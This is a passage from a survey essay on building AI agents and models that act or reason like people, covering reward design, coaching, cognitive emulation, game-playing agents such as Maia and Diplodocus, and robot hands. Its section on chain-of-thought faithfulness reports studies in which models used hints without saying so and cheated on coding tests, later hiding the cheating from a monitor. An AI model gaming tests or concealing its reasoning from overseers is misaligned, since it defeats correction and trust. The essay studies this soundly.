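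The researchers also did not compare the agent with human commanders. An officer told to keep losses low might wait for reconnaissance or hold a company in reserve, while the agent might keep losses low in some other way. A comparison should be feasible, because the researchers designed ReLeGSim for people to play too. They could give officers and the agent the same priority in the same battles and count how often both issued the same command. They describe the work as a proof of concept and expect it to help agents follow doctrine in future.

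### Turning instructions into reward programs

Möbius and colleagues had to write a reward for every priority by hand. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the reward instead. Their method, Language to Hierarchical Rewards (L2HR), turns an English instruction into a short program that calculates extra reward during training. They designed it for tasks with several parts, where people care about the order of the parts as well as how the agent does each one.

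In one test, an agent in a simulated kitchen has to carry apples and eggs from a table to the sink. The instructions are to pick up a different kind of item each time, and to keep away from a stool when fetching or carrying an egg. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and the agent's next action, which isn't enough for the first instruction. After the agent has delivered one apple and one egg, the kitchen looks the same whichever it delivered last, so the current state doesn't show which item should come next.

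L2HR avoids this by splitting the agent's decisions into two levels. At the higher level, the agent chooses a subtask, such as picking up an egg, and the reward for that choice can depend on the previous subtask. At the lower level, it chooses individual movements, and the reward for these can depend on the current subtask. The program can therefore penalise the agent for approaching the stool on its way to an egg but not on its way to an apple.

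The language model, GPT-4o, receives the instruction, a description of the task and parts of the simulation's code. It also receives the approximate size of the ordinary task reward, so that it can choose an extra reward large enough to have an effect but not so large that it disrupts training. In L2HR, the model writes several programs. The method discards any that contain errors, trains agents with the rest, and keeps only agents that score above a set threshold on the task itself.

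Qian and colleagues first checked compliance with rewards they had written by hand to measure how well an agent followed the instructions. They compared L2HR with agents trained on the task alone and with agents whose extra reward GPT-4o had written in the ordinary, single-level form. Besides the kitchen with the stool, they used a rescue task, in which agents had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another and avoid danger zones while carrying them. In a salad-making task, they had to chop the vegetables in a given order. The table shows the share of agents that got the highest possible score for following the instruction about order:

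| | Task reward only | Single-level reward | L2HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type first | 20% | 12.5% | 77% |
| Apples and eggs: alternate | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Salad: chop in the given order | 0% | 10% | 93% |

For the two kinds of written reward, these percentages include only agents that completed the task, and the groups are small (93% is 13 of 14 agents), but the differences are still large. In the rescue results, a fifth of the uninstructed agents followed the instruction without receiving it, so a comparison with uninstructed agents is useful.

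The single-level rewards sometimes did harm. The one GPT-4o wrote for the kitchen with the stool penalised the agent for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an egg, not on the way there. Agents trained with this reward scored worse at avoiding the stool than agents given no instruction (−35.2 on average, compared with −23.4). Reading the English instruction would not reveal this, so it makes sense to test the agent's behaviour as well as check the wording.

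Thirty people recruited online, half for the rescue task and half for the salad, also watched videos of the agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well they followed the written instructions, without knowing how each agent had been trained. L2HR agents averaged 4.76 for finishing one type of supply first, compared with 2.42 for agents with a single-level reward. For the order of chopping, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The raters were a little stricter than the hand-written standard, as 71% of the L2HR agents in the salad task got a perfect rating from everyone.

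This is much better evidence of compliance than two maps, but neither check measured whether the agents behaved like people. The raters compared each video with a sentence, not with what they would have done themselves. An agent could score perfectly for chopping tomatoes before onions and do everything else in a way no cook would. An instruction about order is also far from a complete strategy, and the ordinary task reward governs most of the behavior it doesn't specify.

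The salad task would be a good test of whether the agent behaves like a person, because it is a version of Overcooked, an environment that researchers developed to study how people and AI systems cook together. Researchers could give people the same instruction in the same kitchen and compare their choice of subtask with the agent's at each step. Some people would probably forget the order, or chop an onion first because it was nearer. L2HR would have to change before it could imitate them, because its reward discourages these lapses. Its threshold would also exclude an agent that accurately imitated someone who never finishes the salad.

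## Teaching a machine to reason in ways a person accepts

An instruction to alternate apples and eggs controls one part of an agent's behaviour and leaves the rest to the reward. Another approach teaches the agent a person's reasons for their decisions, so that it can decide as that person would in situations that no instruction covers. A stand-in needs those reasons when conditions change. Ann and Carol, for example, had different reasons but acted the same way until the bus fares went up.

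### Learning a strategy through conversation

In *Strategy-based Learning Through Communication With Humans*, Le and Pinkwart describe agents that learn to settle conflicts by exchanging messages with people. The setting is a simulated airport where driverless vehicles share the roads with vehicles that people control. All the vehicles run on batteries and compete for crossings, charging stations and check-in counters.

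The learning has four phases. In the first, a driverless vehicle detects a conflict. It can see the vehicles near it and where they may go next, so it can work out whether the place it wants to enter will be too full. It has a conflict if

occupying − leaving + arriving + 1 > capacity

where the 1 is the vehicle itself. Suppose a check-in counter has room for two vehicles and two are already there. If one of them is about to leave and another vehicle is on its way, the sum is 2 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so there is a conflict.

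In the second phase, the person starts a conversation using a fixed set of requests. At a crossing, she can ask the driverless vehicle to compare how urgent their trips are, ask it to compare their batteries, or give way. The vehicle stores the sequence of requests and replies, which Le and Pinkwart call a strategy. This is narrower than Chalamish and colleagues' definition because it covers one kind of conflict rather than every decision point.

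The vehicle can learn a person's strategy from the conversation, which it couldn't learn by watching how her vehicle moves. In one sample conversation, the person asks to compare how urgent their trips are, finds that the vehicle's is more urgent, and gives way. In another, she gives way without asking. Her vehicle moves the same way both times, but under the first strategy she would have crossed first if her trip had been more urgent.

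In the third phase, each vehicle involved rates the strategy. A vehicle with a nearly empty battery might give a low rating to a strategy that considers only urgency. A shared database adds up the ratings for each strategy. In the fourth phase, a vehicle that faces a similar conflict uses the strategy with the highest total, and the other vehicles can then rate that strategy again.

Adding up the ratings, instead of averaging them, favours whatever people do most often. Suppose people politely give way ten times, earning a rating of 3 each time, and compare urgency four times, earning a 5 each time. Politeness has the higher total, 30 to 20, although the vehicles gave comparing urgency higher ratings. The vehicles then use politeness themselves, which adds to its total and makes it even harder for comparing urgency to overtake it.

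Le and Pinkwart ran ten simulations with between one and five human-controlled vehicles. In nine, the driverless vehicles and the people used the same strategy most often, and in the tenth, people used two strategies equally often. But the driverless vehicles varied their strategies much less than the people did. In one simulation, people gave way politely 40.4% of the time, compared urgency 30.8% of the time and compared batteries 28.8% of the time, while the driverless vehicles gave way politely 97.9% of the time. A planner who used these vehicles as stand-ins for human drivers would hardly see the other two strategies, which people used in about 60% of cases.

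Le and Pinkwart also conclude that contact with people makes the system more stable. Vehicles with no strategy for a conflict did not survive it. Seven of 30 driverless vehicles survived a simulation without people, while between 17 and 24 survived when people took part. This is evidence that some rule for crossings is better than none, but a rule programmed in advance might have worked just as well. Le and Pinkwart don't mention recruiting participants, so the human choices may have been their own.

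### Coaching by objection

The airport vehicles adopt a person's procedure, but the person cannot correct a vehicle that has misunderstood it. *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches* (Markos, Thoma and Michael, 2022) studies a method that allows such corrections. The machine gives a reason for each conclusion, and a coach can object to the conclusion or the reason. The idea resembles the "Advice Taker", a program that the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed in the 1950s.

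The coach and the machine each have a set of if–then rules, some of which take priority over others. When the machine receives a case, it gives its conclusion and the rule behind it. If the coach objects, she answers with a rule of her own, and the machine adds this rule to its set with a higher priority.

Suppose the machine learns that an animal is a bird and a penguin. It concludes that the animal can fly, because birds can fly. The coach objects that penguins can't. The machine keeps its rule about birds but adds a rule about penguins that overrides it, so it will be right about the next penguin and still conclude that a sparrow can fly.

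The coach can also object to a correct conclusion if the reason is wrong. For example, a machine might conclude that a penguin can't fly because it is black and white. Someone who checked only the machine's answers might not notice the faulty reasoning until it led the machine to conclude that a magpie, which is also black and white, can't fly.

Maclin and Shavlik's reinforcement learner could stop following advice when another behaviour earned more reward, whereas a coached machine drops a rule only where another rule overrides it. The rule a coached machine gives as its reason is the one that produced its conclusion. The reasons people and language models give are not always what produced their conclusions.

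Michael had already proved that the machine will come close to the coach's own rules if her advice is appropriate, in a sense the theory defines. An experiment could test whether people give such advice, but Markos and colleagues did not recruit people as coaches. They explain that most people aren't fluent in formal logic and would probably get tired or become inconsistent over many rounds. The researchers also couldn't have measured success, because nobody has access to the full set of rules in a person's head. Chalamish and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing what agents did with what students had done, but such a comparison reveals little about the reasons behind the behavior.

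### When the coaches are programs

Markos and colleagues used programs as coaches instead. They generated 132 sets of rules, each drawing a yes-or-no conclusion from 20 facts. The coaching program saw only a list of cases with the correct answers, not the rules. They meant this to resemble a person who has learned from experience and can't recite that knowledge on request.

Two of the four coaches used a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions fitted to the cases. One gave the machine all the answers that led to its conclusion. The other gave only enough answers to reach the same conclusion and be more specific than the machine's own reason. The third coach used 20 trees, and the fourth tested rules on copies of the machine and favoured those that improved its answers.

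On new cases, the machine was right 93% of the time with either of the first two coaches, 84% with the third and 80% with the fourth. The first coach's long rules applied to few cases, so the machine gave no answer about 4% of the time but was rarely wrong. With the second coach's shorter rules, it gave no answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer 6% of the time. Ten to 20 pieces of advice were usually enough for fairly good results.

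This is decent evidence that a machine can learn quickly from a coach who is consistent, tireless and fluent in logic. Markos and colleagues call the work a stepping stone towards a study with people and don't claim that their programs fully simulate human coaches.

The programs also left out the most distinctive part of the method, which is correcting a machine that is right for the wrong reason. The three tree-based coaches gave advice only when the machine's conclusion differed from their own. The fourth coach evaluated rules by their effect on the answers and did not use the machine's reasons.

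The machine probably reached many correct answers using different rules from the ones it was meant to learn. With the first two coaches, it finished with clearly fewer rules than the original set. Markos and colleagues count this as a strength, since a shorter set that gives the same answers is more efficient. It is less desirable in a stand-in for a person, because the two sets could disagree much more often if circumstances changed and rare cases became common.

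Markos and colleagues leave open whether human coaches would give advice in any of these ways, stay consistent, or find the process easy. An experiment with people, unlike one with the programs, could also test whether a coach who has accepted the machine's reasons for a while can predict its next conclusion.

### Failing the way people fail

Some AI safety researchers want machines to reason like people because they think this would make the machines' mistakes easier to foresee. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." A chess program built this way would presumably avoid moves like AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert Go players.

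Under the proposal, developers could use any kind of software, provided that it reproduced the steps of human thought and nothing unexplained affected the result. They would not need to simulate the brain. Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean computation that works for reasons nobody understands. It accepts that some Magic would remain, partly because much of human intuition is also unexplained, but wants developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it is.

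The company argues that a system is easier to supervise when it fails as a person would than when its mistakes are unlike anything seen before, because we have long experience of how people fail, and our laws and institutions assume human abilities. It doesn't claim that people are especially safe or rational.

Training a system to copy what people do might not be enough to achieve this. People plan, so a neural network that copies them closely may also learn to plan. Its aims could differ from theirs but lead to the same actions in ordinary situations. In an extreme situation, it might then do something no person would. This is the same problem as in the case of Ann and Carol, but with higher stakes.

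Conjecture suggests a check that would suit any stand-in. Replacing the people in a scheme with these systems should not drastically change how the scheme behaves. But the company expects that developers can largely leave out emotions, values and desires. That could make the systems fail the check in a game like the ultimatum game, where people reject unfair offers more often in live play than when they choose in advance.

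One objection is that human-like systems would perform worse. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) accepts that they would be less powerful than the superintelligent systems other companies are aiming for. Conjecture's earlier post notes that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, is stronger and in some ways simpler than Deep Blue, which needed a great deal of human work. A company competing to build the best assistant may not accept that loss of performance. Someone who needs a stand-in for people has less reason to mind, because a program that plays much better than people can't fill that role.

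Imitating people's errors is a more serious problem for an assistant. A patient wouldn't want an automated doctor to overlook a symptom just because human doctors often do. Imitating an error can also make it worse, because a thousand copies of one system may all make it at once, whereas a thousand people would vary.

People aren't always easy to predict, either. The decision scientists in Morris and colleagues' study greatly underestimated how well people know their own priorities. I still find the argument for foreseeable failure plausible, but only as a comparison with systems that are even harder to predict.

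### From proposal to software

Conjecture planned to divide human reasoning into explicit steps and build a component for each, using language models sparingly and keeping a person involved. Users would be able to read and correct the steps.

Teaching a machine to reason this way requires someone to supply the steps, which is difficult when their knowledge is tacit. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) note that mathematicians learn many of their proof techniques from each other by word of mouth. Leahy and Alfour would consider turning such intuitions into software that others could reuse a major milestone.

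A readable step may explain little. In one of their examples, a single line of code prompts a language model for a random fluffy mammal. Anyone can see what the line is for, but not why the model returns a rabbit rather than a fox. If a program relies on many such prompts, a user can follow the order of the steps without knowing how the model carries out any of them.

Readable steps can also become hard to manage. Leahy and Alfour describe Voyager, a system in which the language model GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them later. Some of the programs are sensible, such as one for making a chest, but others are narrow and badly organised, such as a second version of a program for mining exactly five coal ores. A person could read any one of them and still struggle to predict what the whole collection would do.

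By the end of 2024, cognitive emulation had become the last of five phases in Conjecture's plan, after a platform for building AI applications and a new programming language. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had already done a fair amount of work on it. But none of the company's three accounts of the idea includes a test of whether a finished system reasoned or failed as people do. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down.

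### Supervising the steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the nonprofit research organisation Ought, made a related proposal a year before Conjecture. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues that developers should build AI systems from steps that people can understand and check, instead of training them only on results. When a system judges whether a medical treatment works, it may take years to find out if the judgement was right, but a doctor can check today whether the system found the relevant trials and read them correctly. A system trained only on results may also learn to score well on the chosen measure without doing what its developers wanted.

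Ought applied these ideas to Elicit, an assistant for searching and summarising research, which became a separate company in 2023.

Checking steps can even improve performance. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in a language model's solutions to maths problems. They used the labels to train a second model to choose the best of many attempted solutions. It chose a correct solution for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

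This success doesn't make the solver more like a person, because the labels record whether a step is correct, not whether anyone would have taken it. Not all developers have kept to the approach, either. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) describes training a reasoning model mainly on whether its final answers were correct, and lists scoring individual steps among its unsuccessful attempts.

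Imitative generalisation is a more theoretical proposal from the researcher Paul Christiano, which Barnes (2021) explains in *Imitative Generalisation*. It concerns questions where nobody can check the machine's answer directly. The machine searches for a written guide, z, that would help a person to predict the known answers y from the questions x. It chooses the guide with the highest value of

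log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The first term increases with how plausible the person finds the guide before seeing the data, and the second with how well she predicts the known answers when she uses it. People then use the guide to answer new questions, and the machine learns to imitate them.

Suppose every husky in a set of photographs stands on snow, and every other dog stands on grass. The guides "huskies stand on snow" and "huskies look like wolves" fit the photographs equally well, so the second term is the same for both. The first term favours the guide about wolves, because a person knows that a dog's breed doesn't depend on where it stands. A machine that imitated a person with this guide would recognise a husky on grass, but one trained only on the photographs might not.

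The method is meant to produce the answer a person would give if she had learned from all the machine's data. That answer could be very useful, but it is not a prediction of what real people would say, since they haven't seen the data. A guide to everything in a large model might also be too long for anyone to read. The proposal seems to have remained largely theoretical, and Barnes went on to found METR, which tests what AI models can do.

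### Whether the stated steps produced the answer

Many language models already write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person can check this text and object to any step she wouldn't accept, but recent experiments suggest that it often leaves out part of how the model reached its answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39%.

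People have similar lapses, like the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. But this resemblance doesn't make the models better stand-ins, because a hint that sways a model may not sway a person.

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by getting round the tests. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

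They then tried penalising the first model for writing about cheating. After enough training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it. The same problem could arise when training a machine to give reasons that people accept. If the reward depends on how the reasons look, the machine can earn it by changing the text without changing what it does.

The problem may be smaller when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models could hide their intentions in such tasks only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions from people. A model can easily use a hint about a multiple-choice answer without writing anything down, so the results of Chen and colleagues may exaggerate how much models leave out when working through a long problem.

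More capable models can do more of a task without written steps, though, so a reader may learn less from their chain of thought even if every step in it is true.

One way to test a written step is to change it and see whether the answer changes. In Machine Coaching, deleting the rule about penguins would make the machine conclude again that penguins can fly. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut language models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer usually changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, where a person's correction to a step would have made little difference to the answer.

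## Game-playing agents held close to human play

One way to ensure that an agent's reasons produce its choices is to build the agent out of those reasons. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes one such agent, Cyclone. It won a contest that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held among its staff to find a program that could play the card game Hanabi well with strangers.

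Hanabi players work together to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for each card they place, so a perfect score is 25. Each player holds her cards facing outwards, so she can see her partner's cards but not her own. On her turn, she gives her partner a clue (by pointing out all his red cards, for example), plays a card or discards one. The supply of clues is limited, and the game ends the third time anyone plays a card that doesn't fit.

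### Twelve weighted reasons

Cyclone rates every possible move on twelve factors, which Kantack chose with help from intermediate players. Some concern the cards themselves, such as playing a card that fits or discarding one the team can spare. Others reflect human conventions. When a clue singles out one card, for instance, people often mean that their partner should play it. The value of a move is

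w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂h₁₂

where each w is a fixed weight and each h is, for nearly all the factors, the probability that the move leads to a particular event. The agent makes the move with the highest value and doesn't look further ahead.

Suppose the agent knows that the team can spare a card, which has a 50% chance of fitting on a pile. If a safe discard has a weight of 0.1 and a successful play has a weight of 1, discarding is worth 0.1 and playing is worth 0.5, so the agent plays the card. If a safe discard had a weight of 0.6, the agent would discard the card instead.

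To make the agent play like a person, Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and looked for weights that reproduced them. In each round he took four weights, tried a lower, an unchanged and a higher value for each, and kept the best of the 81 combinations. He stopped when no change helped. The resulting "human-like" version matched his choice in 64.2% of the recorded situations.

That is a good result for a game with up to 20 possible moves per turn. It probably overstates the agreement slightly, because Kantack measured it on the same decisions he had used to choose the weights. Like the students' agents written to score well, the versions he tuned for high scores also agreed with their author fairly often, so some of the agreement must come from the factors rather than the fitted weights.

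The players who suggested the factors also guessed the weights. Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, report that these weights needed significant changes before they predicted human decisions accurately. They conclude that players couldn't correctly state how much each factor mattered to them. However, the guesses were meant to describe people in general, and the recorded decisions came from one man. This may explain the apparent conflict with the study of rental homes, where people's stated weights were close to the fitted ones.

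The fitted weights may not be what he cared about, either. Kantack and colleagues show that a mistaken view of the game can have the same effect as a different set of weights. A player who overestimates the chance that a card will fit acts like one who cares more about getting cards played. These two players would respond differently to better information about the cards, just as Ann and Carol responded differently to higher bus fares.

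Readable weights at least make errors easier to find. The published table gives a positive weight to playing a card that doesn't fit when the team has already made two such mistakes. This would reward the agent for ending the game, so the sign is presumably a misprint. Another weight is 4 in one of the two papers and −4 in the other.

### A copy of one player as a practice partner

The human-like version scored significantly worse than other versions when it played with copies of itself. This is expected, since Kantack fitted it to a person's decisions, including any bad ones. The version he tuned for playing with copies of itself averaged 20.6 points.

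Kantack then used the human-like version as a substitute for himself. Tuning the agent to play with its own copies had taken 200 games for each of the 81 combinations, or 16,200 games per round, far more than a person would play. So he had a third version, which he called "human-complementary", practise with the human-like one, and adjusted the third version's weights to get the highest joint score.

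The human-like version had no penalty for giving a clue that singles out a card that doesn't fit, while the human-complementary version had a large one (−5). The human-complementary version also put less weight on playing a card its partner had singled out than the version tuned for its own copies did (1.5 compared with 5). It gave reliable clues but relied less on the clues it received, which makes sense with a partner who is sometimes careless.

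In the contest, 21 people played with seven anonymous agents. The human-complementary version averaged 16.5 points, about four more than a leading research agent of the time. Kantack reports a previous record of 15.8 for play with people, though with a different group of players, and an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website.

It isn't clear how much the practice with a substitute human contributed. Kantack and colleagues had expected the human-complementary version and the version tuned to play with copies of itself to score differently with people, but during development two very experienced players averaged the same score with both. Two players are too few to settle the question, and Kantack and colleagues give no contest results for the version tuned to play with its copies. The twelve human factors might have been enough to make the agent a good partner without the practice.

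### The human anchor

Cyclone's factors apply only to Hanabi, and a person had to devise them. A more general method starts with a model of how people play, usually a neural network trained to predict their moves, and penalises the agent for departing from it. Researchers call this model an anchor. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used anchors in chess, Go, Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy.

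Let τ(a) be the probability that the human model gives to move a, π(a) the probability that the agent makes that move, and Q(a) the result the agent expects from it. The agent chooses its probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

The first sum is the expected result. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the agent plays exactly like the human model and grows the more they differ. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

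At the maximum, the agent can't gain by making one move slightly more likely and another slightly less likely. This means that Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/τ(a)] must be the same for every move. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

where ∝ means that the agent scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people make the first of two moves 70% of the time and the second 30%, but the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. With λ = 5, the second move's 0.3 is multiplied by exp(0.2), or about 1.22, and becomes 0.37. After scaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the agent makes the first move with probability 0.66 and the second with probability 0.34, which is close to human play. With λ = 0.25, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55, and the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.96. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 1.18.

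The anchor avoids one problem with rewarding an agent for following people. In the park, a bonus for staying on the path sent every fully trained agent the same way, whereas an anchored agent can keep a mixture of routes. An anchored agent also rarely makes moves that people rarely make. Suppose a move like AlphaGo's move 37 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the human model and is worth 1 more than the alternatives. With λ = 0.25, the agent plays it about 0.5% of the time. The agent plays it more than half the time only when λ is below about 0.11.

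Anchoring an agent to a model of human play always pushes the agent towards better moves than the model would make. If the model already predicts people's mistakes accurately, this push makes the agent a worse stand-in for people. The push can improve predictions only where the model underestimates how well people play.

### Predicting moves in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Agents trained to imitate strong players seem to play worse than those players. Jacob and colleagues used Maia, a set of neural networks trained to predict the moves of chess players at different ratings, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 played well below their level, probably because it predicts a move from the position without working out what might happen next.

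Jacob and colleagues therefore added a search through possible continuations. In chess and Go, they used a standard search method that has a similar penalty built in, and they varied how strongly the human model guided it. The table shows how often each version's first choice was the move the person had made:

| | Human model alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
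| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rating 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small, and barely larger than the margin of error at a rating of 1100. They grow with the players' rating, which fits the idea that stronger players look further ahead. When the anchor was too weak, the search made predictions worse at every level.

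The effect on playing strength was much larger than the effect on predicting human moves. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the human model alone and still predicted people's moves better than it did. Agents that differ by one percentage point in matched moves can therefore differ greatly in results, so a designer who needs both to be realistic should check both. Jacob and colleagues didn't test their agents against people.

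Diplomacy is harder because it combines competition with cooperation. Seven players fight for territory on a map and write their orders at the same time, and each often needs help from a rival. In the version the researchers used, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

With λ = 0.1, the anchored agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model, and scored 1.4 times as much as that model in games against six copies of it. With a lighter anchor (λ = 0.001), it beat a search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction. Anchoring clearly improved on imitation at predicting people in chess and Go, but it didn't clearly do so here.

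Starting from human play and then training without an anchor, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo, wasn't enough to keep agents close to human play. One Diplomacy agent that began with a model of human play and then learned from games against itself predicted only 37.8% of human orders. A similar agent that learned entirely from self-play predicted 29.1%.

### Playing Diplomacy with people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why an agent that learns by itself can fail with people even after unlimited training. There are usually many workable conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few of them. For example, an agent that invented a language with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

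Diplodocus is an agent trained by having anchored players compete with each other. Training used a range of λ values rather than a single one, because some people may keep closer to the usual way of playing than others. When Diplodocus plans a move, it models the other players as following the anchor fairly closely, but uses a low λ for its own play.

Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and came first and third in a rating that accounted for their opponents.

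This is strong evidence that the agent played well with people, but it doesn't show that the agent played like them. Bakhtin and colleagues designed it to follow human play less closely than it expected others to. The model of the other players is therefore a better stand-in for Diplomacy players than the agent that won. Similarly, in Kantack's work, the stand-in was the copy that scored badly. The tournament gives only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the model of the other players, since it measured scores rather than predictions.

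### Maia and its successors

Maia's developers trained it on chess games from the website Lichess, without giving it a description of how people play. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that it doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. The first version, from 2020, had a separate network for each range of ratings. Maia-2, from 2024, is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input, in 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. As *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains, its objective is to match human play at a given level, including mistakes. A user can therefore keep the position the same and see how the predicted move changes with the player's rating.

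Maia seems to have learned some human habits. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired it with Leela, a much stronger program, which could have led it into positions unlike those it had trained on. Most of the human biases the researchers looked for still appeared in Maia's moves. One exception was people's preference for advancing over retreating, as Maia showed no more bias than Leela against moving pieces backwards.

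Choosing the most likely human move can also make an agent too strong. Jacob and colleagues point out that the Maia networks for weak players appear to outperform the players they imitate, because individual mistakes average out. If beginners blunder in different ways, the most common move in each position may still be sensible. A simulation of beginners should therefore sample moves according to their predicted probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one.

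The latest version, Maia-3, is the most accurate so far. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast games, leaving out the first ten moves of each game and any positions after a player was down to 30 seconds.

| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| Allie (2025), with search | 55.9% |
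| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

Much of the progress seems to come from giving the model the game's history. The original Maia and Maia-2 use only the current position, while Allie uses all the moves so far and Maia-3 uses the previous seven positions. Monroe and colleagues found that these seven positions improved predictions substantially, but that adding earlier ones made no significant difference. A player needs little more than the current position to find the best move, but a person who has started a plan may carry on with it. A rule that chooses moves from the current position alone will miss this, so a strategy for a human-like chess player has to take earlier moves into account.

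*Otter* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its full model, which also uses the time on the clock and earlier moves, predicted 55.23% of human moves, compared with 47.61% for a version given only the position. The paper also compares the full model's result with the 53.25% that Maia-2's developers reported, but that figure comes from a different set of games. Neither figure is directly comparable with those in the table above.

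### Very strong players and individual players

Models of human play are less reliable for the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses a chess engine, Stockfish, to evaluate the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probabilities. A small network trained on human games then adjusts those probabilities. This network can learn when people find the better move, whereas a fixed anchor favours that move by the same factor in every position.

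For players rated 3000 or more in fast games, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. This agrees with the earlier finding that calculation matters more at higher levels. The predictions hardly changed for players rated below 2800, but this is limited evidence about weaker players, because Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations for only a small part of their games.

Carlson also found that between 76% and 98% of the original "human" records for players rated 3000 or more came from accounts that Lichess had labelled as programs or flagged for breaking its rules. He removed these records, but those of players who secretly use an engine and haven't been caught would remain. Their moves would make Stockfish's evaluations look like a better guide to human play than they are. Anyone who trains a stand-in on records from the internet should check for the same problem.

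Knowing who is playing has usually helped less than one might expect. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that training Maia-2 further on individual players' games raised accuracy by only 0.5% on average. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which models individuals from few games, describes a gain of 2.5 percentage points as significant. According to Carlson, earlier researchers gained four to five points, but they needed at least 5,000 games from each player.

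Part of the reason is that people don't always make the same choice twice, which keeps the best possible score well below 100%, as it did for the students' agents. But people do have personal styles, and Carlson cites work that identified players from their games with high accuracy. A model can therefore miss most of what makes a player recognisable and lose only a few points of accuracy. That may not matter if the model is standing in for a typical 1500-rated player, but it does matter to someone who wants to practise against a particular rival.

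### Limiting an agent to human movements

A chess player chooses from a few dozen moves, but a robot hand can bend its joints in endlessly many ways, most of which no person would use. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, limit the agent to movements taken from human demonstrations. Their method, Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), cuts the demonstrations into short sequences of actions (nine actions worked best), and a neural network reduces these to a fixed set of typical sequences. The agent learns which sequence to use through reinforcement learning. The network adapts the chosen sequence to the current situation, and the agent carries it out in full before choosing again.

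The researchers tested MAQ on four tasks for a simulated hand, with 25 demonstrations of each. They added it to three learning algorithms. The table shows results for RLPD, which was the most successful of the three without MAQ. A similarity of 1 means the agent's movements were as close to the human movements as those were to each other, and 0 means they were no closer than random movements.

| Task | Similarity, RLPD alone | Similarity, with MAQ | Success, RLPD alone | Success, with MAQ |
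|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | −0.06 | 0.76 | 96% | 93% |
| Hammer a nail | −0.03 | 0.68 | 100% | 56% |
| Twirl a pen | 0.48 | 0.54 | 62% | 42% |
| Move a ball | 0.03 | 0.27 | 14% | 17% |

Guo and colleagues say that the agents became more similar to people without a significant loss of success. That is fair for the door task but not for the hammer task. With the other two algorithms, average success rose, but the agents with MAQ never hammered in the nail, even though they scored above 0.6 for similarity to people on that task. The similarity scores are also rough, because the researchers kept only two or three demonstrations of each task for testing.

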